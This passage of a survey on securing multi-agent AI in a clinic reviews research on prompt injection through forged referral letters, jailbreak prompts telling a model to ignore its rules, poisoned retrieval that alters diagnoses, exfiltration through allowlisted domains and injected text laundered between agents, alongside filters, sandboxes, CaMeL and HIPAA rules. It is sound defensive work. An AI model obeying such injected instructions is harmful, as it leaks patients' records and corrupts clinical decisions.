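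They first compared these numbers with and without a statement of the user's permissions. The differences were concentrated in a few directions. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, 13 dimensions out of 3,584 accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT therefore learns a small set of directions, 32 in the main tests, and a separate correction for each permission level. At one layer of the model, it replaces the internal state h with

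h + α × Rᵀ(ψ(Rh) − Rh)

Here R extracts the 32 directions from h, ψ applies the correction for the user's permission level, and Rᵀ converts the change back to the full state. The strength α was 0.5. The offset version of ψ can shift and recombine the 32 values, while the gated version only scales each one down.

The researchers tested PERMIT on MedicalSys, a dataset of medical-system documents, with four levels of permission. In the attack test, prompts told the model, Llama-3.1-8B, to ignore its rules or to pretend that the user was an administrator.

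| Method | Answers that leaked | Score for permitted information (F1, from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions stated in the prompt | 14.0% | 0.823 |
| ControlNet, an earlier method | 7.8% | 0.718 |
| PERMIT, gated | 2.2% | 0.819 |
| PERMIT, offset | 1.0% | 0.835 |

PERMIT leaked far less than the prompt did, with almost no loss of permitted information. But the attack test included only the model that was easier to control. On the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, the gated version leaked in 11.0% of answers even without an attack. The example attack is also simple and comes from the user, whereas the instruction in a forged letter would be hidden in the document.

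The reported leak rate may also understate the problem. The researchers counted an answer as a leak only if it repeated text from a forbidden field, so they could have missed paraphrases. A clinic that rents its model usually can't change the model's internal state anyway. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and describe PERMIT as an addition to ordinary access control, which seems right.

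### Checking a message against its recipient

Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter called RECONS that treats the same fact differently depending on who will receive it.

Suppose the intake agent writes to the scheduling agent, giving the patient's name, her membership number and a remark that she may need reassurance because of her low mood years ago. RECONS would process the message in three steps:

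1. **Detect.** Patterns, name recognition and a language model look for sensitive values. Ideally they find all three.
2. **Decide.** A policy states which recipients may have each value. The scheduling agent may have the name only.
3. **Transform.** The filter encrypts the membership number into another number of the same format, which software with the key can reverse. A language model rewrites the remark about mood, and the filter deletes it if the rewritten version still reveals the depression.

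The filter would leave the membership number unchanged in a message to the insurer's agent. It can tailor data to the recipient only when the recipient is identified, as in hand-off messages and reads from shared memory. For logs, files and tool inputs, it uses a fixed list of permitted fields.

The researchers tested RECONS on 405 scenarios that they had not used to develop it. "Leaked" below is the share of forbidden values that still got through, and "kept" is the share of permitted values that reached their recipient.

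| Filter | Leaked | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, an open-source privacy filter | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Delete every value detected | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS with a fixed list of permitted fields | 29.8% | 100% |
| RECONS with recipient-specific rules | 29.3% | 94.1% |

Without a filter, 96.7% of forbidden values leaked. RECONS cut this by more than two thirds while keeping most permitted values. But the fixed list prevented almost as many leaks and kept every permitted value, so nearly all the advantage over deleting everything came from simply having a list. Recipient-specific rules made little difference, partly because only 10 of the 405 scenarios contained a field that anyone was allowed to receive. A referral would be a better test because the insurer and the scheduler need different fields.

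The larger problem is that the filter failed to detect the value in 95.5% of the remaining leaks, so no rule about recipients could have helped. Values whose detection depended on meaning still leaked 55.7% of the time.

Ogundoyin and Ikram had a language model rate how well the filtered text preserved the original meaning, but they did not measure whether agents could still complete their tasks. RECONS scored 83.5%, against 99.3% for deleting everything detected. Deletion seems unlikely to preserve meaning better, and the researchers don't treat the gap as evidence that it does. The AgentLeak interceptor test is still the better guide to how much filtering interferes with agents' work, because it counted completed tasks.

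### Checking a fact's whole route

A filter that checks each message separately can miss leaks that involve several messages. For example, a scheduling agent might receive a fact it is allowed to see, then pass it to an agent that shouldn't have it. Harmless facts can also reveal sensitive ones when combined. The time and room of a patient's appointment, together with the schedule of clinics that use the room, can reveal which clinic the patient is attending.

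*Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, 2026) describes a method that checks for both problems before releasing a fact. It builds on contextual integrity, the theory that sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting, including those for who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. The method needs a task graph, a plan of the agents and the hand-offs between them.

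1. When an agent requests stored data, software divides the reply into single facts.
2. For each fact, a language model acts as judge. It considers each planned hand-off, the recipient's task, the rules that apply and what the recipient already knows.
3. In full-scope mode, the software releases the fact only if the judge approves every later hand-off. In auto-region mode, it releases the fact as far as the judge approves and sets up a filter at each point where approval ends.
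4. The filter compares each outgoing sentence with the blocked fact, first for the exact value and then, using small local models, for meaning. It removes sentences that match, or the whole message if it can't separate them safely.

In the referral, the intake agent needs the patient's test results for the insurer, but the scheduling agent must not get them. Full-scope mode would withhold the results from the intake agent because it later hands off to the scheduling agent, so the approval request would lack its justification. Auto-region mode would release the results to the intake agent and filter only the messages to the scheduling agent.

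The researchers tested both modes on their own benchmark, MAPLE-Bench, which has 144 cases, 36 of them in healthcare. Each case has four working agents, one or two of them compromised, and includes 30 invented facts and five multiple-choice questions that the agents must answer. For one question, the agents combine a patient's availability with a list of free slots to find the time of a rehabilitation call.

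The table's disclosure and exposure figures are averages per case. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the agents, and GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge. The last two columns show how accuracy changed with the judge.

| Method | Improper disclosures | Distinct improper facts seen by compromised agents | Correct answers, Luna as judge | Correct answers, Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 15.84 | 2.90 | 81.0% | 81.0% |
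| Check when memory releases a fact | 10.47 | 1.58 | 83.3% | 78.1% |
| Check every transfer as it happens | 6.11 | 0.99 | 80.7% | 74.0% |
| Task graph, auto-region | 1.49 | 0.35 | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| Task graph, full-scope | 0.62 | 0.16 | 77.9% | 62.2% |

With Luna as the judge, auto-region mode removed about 90% of improper disclosures and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. With Haiku as the judge, accuracy fell by almost 13 points in auto-region mode and 19 in full-scope mode, apparently because a weaker judge blocks many facts that the agents need. These losses are larger than they look, because an agent that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. The judge used about 133,000 extra tokens per case in auto-region mode and 145,000 in full-scope mode, which could add noticeable cost and delay at a busy clinic.

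MAPLE-Bench is easier than a real referral in important ways. Its stored facts are already separate and labelled, whereas a letter mixes them in one paragraph. This may partly explain why leakage is so much lower than with RECONS, although the two tests also count leaks differently. The task graph stays fixed during each case, but a real plan changes if the cardiologist orders another test. The method also assumes that all messages pass through monitored channels, so the clinic would need network isolation to block other routes.

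Auto-region mode looks like the better default for a clinic. Full-scope mode suits facts that no agent in the task needs, such as the remark about trouble at home.

### When withholding data harms the patient

An agent that can't see a patient's allergies or current medicines can contribute to a dangerous decision. For example, some clinics inject a contrast medium during an echocardiogram, and a few patients are allergic to one of its ingredients. The scheduling agent doesn't need to see the allergy if a nurse checks the chart before the test. But if staff have come to rely on the agent's summary instead, withholding the allergy from the agent could injure a patient.

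Withholding data is most dangerous when nobody can tell it is missing. HL7 warns that a server may report a search as successful but leave out results the user isn't allowed to see. An agent that gets an empty list of allergies could then report that the patient has none. Health Samurai describes an intake tool that never assumes this from an empty list and asks the patient to confirm it. Software should also tell the agent whether the record contains no allergies or the agent isn't allowed to see them, at least where revealing that a restriction exists does no harm.

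Masking has similar risks. A birth year is enough for a 58-year-old with chest pain, but a newborn's dose can depend on age in days. Format-preserving encryption can turn a date of birth into another believable date, and an agent might then use that date to match the wrong patient. A visible label such as "date withheld" is safer when the recipient might act on the value.

A clinic can often send an instruction instead of the data behind it. If a patient has to stop a heart drug before a test, the intake agent can tell the scheduling agent that a nurse must phone her a week beforehand, without naming the drug. But an agent that helps to prescribe or calculate doses should get all allergies and current medicines by default, including psychiatric medicines, because these can interact with other drugs.

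None of the three experiments measures clinical harm. MAPLE-Bench weights all wrong answers equally, including those about a phone call, so even a loss of one percentage point could matter if the missing facts were allergies. Before using such a filter, a clinic should test it on cases where the withheld fact would change the treatment.

### Emergency access

Strict limits will sometimes block a clinician who urgently needs a chart. Many EHRs therefore offer emergency access, often called "break-the-glass". The clinician gives a reason and gets the chart immediately, and the system records the event for later review.

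Staff can abuse emergency access to look up a neighbour or a celebrity, since the review comes after they have read the chart. Review also becomes less effective if ordinary permissions are too tight, because clinicians then need emergency access every day and reviewers are likely to miss the improper uses among so many legitimate ones.

Agents make the abuse easier to scale. A forged letter could say a patient has collapsed and the clinic must send her full history at once. A model that accepted the letter as genuine could write a convincing reason for sending it, and a compromised agent could repeat this for hundreds of patients before anyone reviewed the log.

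An agent should therefore be able to request emergency access but not approve it. A clinician must approve it through a channel that the agent's tools can't reach. An earlier version of the program that Health Samurai describes instead accepted a line in the agent's own request as proof that a person had confirmed an action. Its developers removed this check for actions such as phone calls because the sender could forge the line. They still use it for changes to clinical records, though they acknowledge that it doesn't prove a person approved them.

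Approved emergency access should cover one patient, name the clinician and expire within hours. It should also trigger an immediate alert to the privacy team. The limits on sending should stay in place, because a doctor who needs to read a chart in an emergency rarely needs an agent to forward it to an insurer.

In most emergencies, the clinician can open the chart directly, so the agent needs no special access. An unconscious patient with records at several other hospitals is a harder case, because an agent could collect them faster than a person could. Hospitals could agree in advance to release a short emergency summary of one named patient's allergies, current medicines and major conditions, and to require a clinician's approval for anything more.

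## Isolating agents so that a compromise stays contained

Scopes and filters limit what the clinic's agents see, but the intake agent still has to read whatever arrives by fax, and a forged letter may eventually get past its model. Segmentation divides systems, data and permissions so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. It is designed to limit what a model can reach after an attacker has hijacked it.

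The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends separate agents for separate functions, strict boundaries at hand-offs, and no write access to logs. It also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out agents that read referral letters. Hospitals are deploying such agents anyway, so it matters how well isolation works when the data is sensitive.

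### Separate agents and server-built prompts

If the clinic runs a single agent for intake, scheduling and approval requests, anyone who hijacks it gets all its tools and everything it has read. With a separate agent for each job, an attacker who hijacks the scheduling agent can see some open appointment slots and a few contact details, but can't fax anything because that agent has no fax tool. Software outside the model has to enforce the tool list, because a hijacked model may try to call tools it shouldn't have.

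An agent's memory also needs to be divided. If one long conversation handles every letter, an attacker can use a forged letter to request the contents of earlier ones. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that starts a separate copy of an agent for each user and task, then shuts it down after five idle minutes. But the copy's files and history return when the conversation resumes, and so would any malicious note saved among them. Benkovich and Valkov work for the company that makes the platform, and they report no attack tests.

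Where software assembles the model's input also matters. Some applications keep the prompt data in the user's browser and send it to the server with each request. A user with a common tool for intercepting web traffic can then change the patient number or the instructions before they reach the server. If the server builds the prompt from the database, the user has no copy to edit and the database's access rules still apply. This stops a dishonest user from tampering with requests, but it doesn't protect against a forged letter already in the database.

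### A medical-report application before and after a redesign

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested these measures together in an existing application that writes reports on hospital visits, including those for suspected Covid-19. The patients were fictional, and the X-rays came from a research dataset.

In the original design, one agent had every tool and the prompts came from data held in the browser. Every request went through a single conversation opened when the application started, so one user's injection could retrieve another patient's report.

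Kearns divided the work among four agents:

- The router chooses the agents and tools that a report needs, and sees no patient data.
- The patient search agent fetches the record and passes on the fields that the other agents require.
- The X-ray agent looks up similar images and runs Covid-Net, a conventional image classifier. It has no access to demographic details.
- The document agent writes the report.

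Each agent handles one request and keeps no conversation history. The server builds the prompts, and a policy file lists the tools each agent may call. A filter scores incoming text for signs of injection, and a final check looks for unauthorised tool calls.

Kearns ran both designs in May and June 2026 on five small, inexpensive models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of three attack routes had 20 attacks, and each attack ran once per model and design. Altering the request in transit worked 59% of the time in the original design and was impossible in the new one, which left 500 trials in total. The success rate of poisoned retrieval, where the attacker's text sits in notes attached to the reference X-rays, fell from 31% to 10%. The success rate of text injected into the chart's free-text fields fell from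 42% to 25%. Both reductions were statistically significant.

The attacker's goal made a larger difference than the route. The table combines the poisoned-retrieval and chart-field attacks.

| Attacker's goal | Trials per design | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report's text | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |
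| All goals outside the report task | 120 | 21.7% | 2.5% |
| Alter the diagnosis through poisoned retrieval | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Alter the diagnosis through chart fields | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |

Attacks outside the report task mostly failed because they needed something the agents no longer had. The redesign stopped seven attempts at tool misuse that had succeeded before. In six of them, the attacker still fooled the model into trying to make the call, but the policy file blocked it.

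Of the 35 attacks that still worked after the redesign, 32 changed the diagnosis, which requires only that the document agent do its normal job of reading clinical notes and writing a report. Two of the chart-field attacks posed as a physician's note giving a specific probability of Covid-19, and both worked on all five models in both designs. Kearns hypothesizes that poisoned retrieval became less effective because the X-ray agent passes on a structured result, whereas the chart's free text goes straight to the document agent. Kearns proposes having ordinary software write the classifier's result into the report after the model has finished, but did not test this.

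The evidence on disclosure is weaker than the table suggests. Successful disclosures fell from nine to three, which is not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.070). The remaining three revealed hidden instructions, tool lists or processing details. Disclosures of patient records fell from seven to none. The same test on patient records alone would give a p-value of about 0.016, which Kearns does not report. But Kearns sorted the attacks by goal after seeing the results, and the trials were not independent because he ran the same scenarios on every model. No disclosures in 70 trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

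The experiment also doesn't show which control to adopt, because Kearns did not test the controls separately. The redesign stopped 43 attacks that had worked against the original design and let through five that had failed against it. According to the logs, the policy file stopped six of the 43 and the injection filter stopped at most six. The other 31 could be due to the server-built prompts, the division of data, the final check or luck. The original design was also unusually weak, and one well-secured agent might have done nearly as well as four.

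Kearns wrote the attacks and the filter's reference phrases, then scored the results alone, knowing which design had produced each one. Kearns works for a partner of Mendix, whose development platform the application runs on, but received no funding from either company. Larger models might resist more of these attacks.

### Why reach matters more than the success rate

Isolation makes an attack less likely to succeed and leaves less data for it to take. An illustrative calculation separates these two effects, using Kearns's disclosure rates and a hypothetical clinic with 400,000 records that receives one hostile document.

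Expected records exposed = disclosure rate × records within the agent's reach

| Disclosure rate | 400,000 records within reach | One patient within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 12.9% (before) | 51,600 | 0.129 |
| 4.3% (after) | 17,200 | 0.043 |

The expected exposure falls by a factor of 1.2 million from the top left of the table to the bottom right. The lower disclosure rate accounts for a factor of 3, and the smaller reach for a factor of 400,000. A clinic that limited the agent to one patient without lowering the disclosure rate would still expect only 0.129 records exposed per hostile document.

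The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that a successful attack exposes every record the agent can reach. An agent fetches records in batches, so staff might notice and stop it partway. But even if they stopped it after 1,000 records, the expected exposure at the higher rate would be 129 records, a thousand times more than if the agent could reach only one patient's record. Kearns's rates also include disclosures that contained no patient data, so they probably overstate the risk to records.

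An attacker who sent a thousand hostile letters would expose about 43 records at the lower rate, but each letter would have to match a real patient and would give the clinic another chance to notice the attack.

Many existing connections make a compromise harder to contain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that EHR connectors typically grant broad access, and treats this as the defining risk for an agent that summarises charts and prepares referral letters. A clinic with limited time should therefore probably narrow the agent's access scopes before trying to make the model slightly harder to fool. Narrower access does not protect the patient whose chart the agent has open, though, and a compromised agent could still introduce a false diagnosis there.

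### Sandboxes

Some agents can run commands or write and execute code. If an attacker hijacks one of these agents, restricting its list of tools may give little protection, because a single command can read files, install programs or connect to other machines.

A sandbox confines the agent's program to its own files and processes. It is usually a container, which has its own view of the file system and network but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the computer. A flaw in the kernel could let malicious code escape the container. gVisor reduces this risk by placing another layer of software between the container and the kernel. A virtual machine separates the agent further by running its own kernel. Anthropic cautions in the deployment guide for its agent software that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor, because the software that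 runs them can also have flaws.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends operating-system rules that block access to unauthorised files and services even when an agent carries out a malicious instruction. With these rules in place, an attacker who hijacked the intake agent could not read the scheduling agent's files or move on to the billing system. The hijacked agent could still misuse its own tools, for instance by faxing the letter it had just read.

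### Credential proxies

A credential proxy is a program outside the sandbox that holds the agent's keys. The agent sends a request without a key, and the proxy checks the destination, adds the key and forwards the request. An attacker who controls the agent can make requests through the proxy while the compromise lasts, but can't copy the key and so can't use it from another computer or after the clinic shuts the agent down.

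The proxy can also limit how many requests the agent makes and keep a record of them. That record is more trustworthy than the agent's own, provided the agent can't write to it.

AI companies have started to build this arrangement into their products. VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* describes two Anthropic features that move control of credentials from the agent to the edge of the network. When the article appeared, one was in public beta and the other in research preview.

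### Outbound allowlists

An outbound allowlist names the only network destinations an agent may contact. The intake agent's list might contain the EHR, the model provider, the fax service and the insurer's approval agent. If a forged letter causes the model to send a chart to any other address, the network blocks the connection. *The Framing Gap* (2026) explains that such a list blocks data theft without inspecting the message, so rewording or encoding the data doesn't help an attacker. An allowlist on the HealthLake MCP server would also have blocked the theft of its credentials through CVE-2026-15643, because the server could not have contacted the attacker's computer.

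Anthropic limits both network and file access in its own coding agent's sandbox. A hijacked agent could send out any file it is allowed to read if only file access were limited, and could tamper with files elsewhere on the machine if only network access were limited.

Allowlists also block legitimate traffic. A clinic that needs to send an urgent result to a hospital that isn't on the list would have to add the hospital or send the result by hand. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the cyber agencies recommend human approval for actions where mistakes could have serious consequences, including outbound network traffic. Approving every message would use up most of the time the agent saves. Approving only new destinations is more realistic, because most clinics deal with the same insurers and hospitals every week.

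### Nine agents at a health technology company

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an attempt to apply these controls to nine working agents at a healthcare technology company whose subsidiaries serve large hospital networks. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives them access to a command line, files and messaging.

An audit on 11 March 2026 found four serious problems. One agent's start-up file contained 12 exposed keys, including credentials for the company's code and for its model provider, and another agent's held a further cloud key. On two machines, any program could read the configuration file that stored the agent's credentials. The company fixed all four problems the same day but had not yet fixed less serious ones, including access tokens left in working files. Six of the nine machines had nothing above low severity.

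These findings are the most useful part of the paper because they come from a real company in the sector and show how credentials accumulate around agents when nobody checks for them. An attacker who hijacked the first agent would have needed to read only one file to get credentials.

Maiti's design has four layers: gVisor sandboxes, a credential proxy beside each agent, an outbound allowlist for each type of agent, and rules for handling prompts. In the prompt layer, the framework attaches verified sender details to each message and marks outside text as untrusted, and the agent's instructions tell the model to respect both. Maiti calls this layer the most brittle because it depends on the model following its instructions.

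Maiti writes in the abstract that the company developed and deployed this architecture, but later calls it the "current migration target". Maiti's comparison shows how much of the migration remained.

| Control | Machines on 9 March 2026 | Target design |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | A file with restricted access | A separate proxy |
| Outbound traffic | Filtered lookups of web addresses, and logs | An allowlist for each agent |
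| Isolation | Separate user accounts | gVisor sandbox |
| Prompt handling | Written rules for the model | Rules, verified sender details and labels on outside text |

The paper can't show that the full design works in practice. Maiti reports a 90-day deployment, but the dated steps cover about five weeks, from 3 February to 11 March.

The claim about attacks has a similar weakness. Maiti takes the eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos* and names the layer that should address each one. The abstract says all eleven are covered, but the body says nine. The nine seem to include one that Maiti describes as only partly covered, and three of them depend entirely on the prompt rules. Nobody replayed the attacks against the fleet. The paper says that labelling untrusted text made agents less likely to follow injected instructions in testing, but gives no numbers.

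Maiti is vice president of trust at Commure, a healthcare technology company, and calls the agents "our production fleet", so this is an insider's account of Commure's work. Maiti has little reason to invent 12 exposed keys, but does have an interest in presenting the remedy as complete. The configurations and audit tools are open source, so an outsider could run the missing tests.

### Security tools as targets

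An AI agent carried out the audit in Maiti's fleet. It can log in to all nine machines and change some of the company's logging settings, so an attacker would gain far more by hijacking it than by hijacking any of the agents it inspects. It also reads files that those agents have written, so an attacker could reach it by injecting an instruction into one of those files.

The company limits the audit agent's permissions and records its actions in logs the agent cannot alter. Maiti acknowledges that these measures do not remove the problem and suggests three alternatives. One is a conventional scanner, which is not vulnerable to prompt injection because it contains no language model. Another is to back the audit records with a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds cryptographic keys. The third is to separate finding problems from fixing them, so that the program that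 reads every machine cannot change any of them. A scanner seems the better choice for finding exposed keys, since keys have a recognisable format that an ordinary program can search for.

Conventional tools can also be compromised. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reports that attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026. LiteLLM is a gateway between applications and AI models, and Anthropic's guide lists it as a possible credential proxy. The software developer Willison (2026) traced the probable start of the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. A proxy keeps credentials in one place, which makes them easier to guard but also makes them a more attractive target. The clinic should give the proxy narrow, short-lived credentials for the same reason it would give them to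 an agent.

### Keeping retrieved text out of the plan

The controls described so far let the model read a forged letter and then choose what to do next, within limits. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, removes that choice. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how its parts fit together:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the letter, and writes a short program for the task.
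2. A quarantined model reads the letter. It has no tools and can only return values, such as a name or a date.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and allows or refuses the call.

For a referral letter, the program might extract the patient's details and the requested test, find the matching chart and send a booking form. If the letter also contains an instruction to send the chart to another number, the program won't send it, because it has no step for that. The instruction may affect the quarantined model's output, but that output only fills in values. If an attacker gets a false fax number into a field the program uses, the policy can block the program from sending patient data there.

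*The Framing Gap* tested a split of this kind on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, that had to summarise a web page while keeping a secret. None of 210 attacks obtained the secret, and nine of ten summaries of clean pages were still usable. The paper calls this a friendly case, because the plan for summarising a page does not depend on the page's content.

Referral letters are harder to handle because they determine what the clinic should do. The planning model has to write branches in advance for outcomes such as an echocardiogram, a routine consultation or an urgent call, and the letter's content selects one. A forged letter could still lead the program to book an unnecessary test. CaMeL also can't check whether a clinical statement is true, so it would not have stopped the false diagnoses in Kearns's experiment.

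Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two flaws in how CaMeL tracks information. It updates a value's label only on the branch that the program takes, so an attacker can sometimes infer a secret from a step that did not happen. And when a policy blocks a program, CaMeL tries again outside the tracked part of the system, so an attacker could learn a secret a little at a time by observing which attempts fail. Turning on the policy checks also halved the number of tasks that CaMeL completed in a set of banking tasks. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with computer-checked security proofs. It completed about as many of those tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks, and only two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded.

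### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

Running CaMeL inside every agent does not make a group of agents safe. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. One queried a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The user asked them to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

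The database agent and the coordinator both treated the instruction as data and carried on as planned. The coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats requests from the coordinator as trusted instructions, so its planning model read the hidden text and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

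The clinic's agents could fail in the same way. If the intake agent writes "Please book this patient" and pastes in a paragraph from the letter, the scheduling agent receives the attacker's words as part of the intake agent's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if at least one tool returns untrusted text and agents can use one tool's output in a request to another.

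The proposed remedy gives each hand-off between agents two channels, one for the instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and one for values from documents and tools, which the planning model never receives. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the clinic, the instruction would always be "book the test for the patient in the attached fields", whatever the letter contained.

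They tested the remedy on office, banking and travel tasks, with 949 attacked tasks per model.

| Model | Attacks that worked without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With two channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that succeeded despite CaMeL in the individual agents had passed from one agent to another. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without help, but they were standard ones, and the researchers caution that an attack adapted to the model might succeed. The two-channel design is most valuable against adapted attacks because its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising them. However, the design relies on its interpreter, which inherits the first of the flaws that Garby and colleagues found.

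### What isolation costs

In Kearns's application, the redesign raised the share of reports that met all of Kearns's accuracy criteria from 72.5% to 86.5%, perhaps because each agent had a smaller job. The median report took between 5 and 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and the type of report, which a clinic would hardly notice for paperwork that used to wait until the next morning. The cost per report changed by between −6% and +20%, except with GPT-4.1-nano on Covid-19 reports, where it rose by 51% to just under two cents.

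Sandboxes also add little delay. Maiti puts gVisor's delay at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection, while the model takes 0.5 to 3 seconds to respond. Reading files takes 20% to 40% longer, but this seldom matters for these agents.

CaMeL causes more tasks to fail. On a benchmark about industrial equipment, running it in each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Adding the second channel lowered success by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the program could not add a step when the data required one. In some cases, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch. In a clinic, that could put last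 year's test results into this month's approval request. A person would have to check such requests, or the program would need to compare the dates.

The largest burden of isolation is probably staff time, which none of these experiments measured. Someone has to maintain the tool lists, write the policies, update the allowlists when a supplier changes its addresses and decide what to do when an agent stops. A large hospital may have people for this, but a small practice will mostly depend on whatever isolation its supplier provides. It can at least ask the supplier how many patients' records each agent can reach.

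### Leaks through permitted destinations

An agent on an isolated network can still send data to any destination on its allowlist. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how the security firm Prompt Armor exploited this. Anthropic's Cowork agent could contact only a short list of domains, including Anthropic's own. An injected instruction made the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account on that domain, where the attacker could collect them later. The allowlist permitted the upload because it checked only the domain, not the account.

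Maiti's target design has the same gap. Its allowlist for operations agents includes Slack and Telegram, so a hijacked agent might be able to send data to an attacker's account on either service. A credential proxy can close much of this gap if it replaces any key the agent supplies with the company's own. The clinic could likewise let its fax tool send only to numbers in its directory of providers.

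The proxy may also misidentify a connection's destination. Anthropic warns that its lightweight sandbox, by default, relies on the destination name that the agent's program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic to check it. Code inside the sandbox can sometimes use a permitted name to reach a different destination. A proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic prevents this, but it takes more work to set up and can read the patient data that passes through it.

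An agent's permitted destinations also include other agents. The intake agent has to contact the insurer's approval agent, so an attacker who has hijacked the intake agent can put a patient's whole history into an approval request. That request would look like any other message to an approved recipient. If the attacker also controls the insurer's agent, or can read its logs, they can get the history without sending anything to a forbidden address.

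The clinic can limit leaks through this route with software that rejects any approval request that doesn't fit a fixed form and allows only one request for each open referral. A hijacked agent could then leak only a few fields about patients whose referrals it was already handling, and it would have to do so slowly.

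## What health-privacy law requires of connected agents

A fixed form for approval requests also helps the clinic comply with US privacy rules, which limit what it may send to an insurer. Health-privacy law applies to the organisations behind an AI agent, not to the agent itself, which nobody can fine or sue. The clinic therefore needs to know which organisation is responsible at each step.

The main US law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), along with the rules the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has made under it. These rules bind insurers, most providers and their business associates, which are companies that handle protected health information (PHI) on their behalf. PHI is, roughly, identifiable health information that one of these organisations holds. A note about depression in a clinic's chart is PHI, but a copy in the patient's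 own app usually isn't.

| Step in the referral | How HIPAA classifies it | Minimum necessary rule | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family doctor faxes the letter | Disclosure to a provider for treatment | Does not apply | The family doctor's practice |
| The intake agent messages the scheduling agent | Use within the clinic | Applies | The clinic |
| The intake agent writes to the insurer's approval agent | Disclosure for payment | Applies | The clinic for what it sends, the insurer for what it requests and does with it |
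| The clinic sends records to the patient's assistant at her request | Disclosure to the patient | Does not apply | The clinic until delivery, then the technology company, mostly outside HIPAA |

### The minimum necessary rule, step by step

Section 164.502(b) of the HIPAA rules requires "reasonable efforts" to limit protected health information (PHI) to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The largest exception covers treatment disclosures to a provider and treatment requests by one. A family doctor may therefore send a cardiologist the whole problem list without deciding whether the cardiologist needs to know about the patient's depression. HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, which a therapist keeps apart from the chart, but not to a diagnosis on a problem list. Separate federal rules, 42 CFR Part 2, set stricter limits for records from many addiction treatment programmes.

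The treatment exception to HIPAA's minimum necessary rule covers disclosures, but HIPAA calls sharing within one organisation a "use". The message from the intake agent to the scheduling agent is a use, so the rule applies even though the clinic is arranging treatment. Section 164.514(d) requires the clinic to identify which staff need PHI and which categories each group needs. It was written about people, but a clinic that has already decided what a receptionist may see could give the scheduling agent the same limits, which would be very close to an allowed set.

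Most of the surplus data that AgentLeak found in hand-off messages would fall under this rule if a US clinic's agents sent it. The law requires only reasonable efforts, so not every surplus field is a violation. But a clinic that has never looked at its agents' hand-off messages would struggle to show that it had made any effort.

The approval request counts as payment because HIPAA's definition of payment expressly includes preauthorisation. The insurer must limit its agent's request to the minimum necessary, and the clinic may rely on the insurer to have done so if that reliance is reasonable. This works fairly well when staff at both offices know what an echocardiogram request normally involves. But if the clinic's intake agent supplies whatever the insurer's approval agent requests, the clinic is relying on the insurer without anyone judging whether that is reasonable, and the approval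 agent may be compromised.

Two firmer limits are easier to put into software. The minimum necessary rule bars the clinic from disclosing an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify why all of it is needed. A patient who pays for a visit in full can generally require the clinic not to tell her insurer about it. An agent can't infer that restriction from the clinical notes, so the record needs a flag that software checks before any data is sent.

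HHS's proposed 2021 changes to the Privacy Rule included another exception to the minimum necessary rule. Before the final rule appeared, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described the exception as covering disclosures involving health plans for care coordination and case management. Such an exception would not cover the approval request, which counts as payment. A clinic whose agents also exchange care plans with insurers should check the final rule's wording before relaxing any filter.

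### Contracts with suppliers

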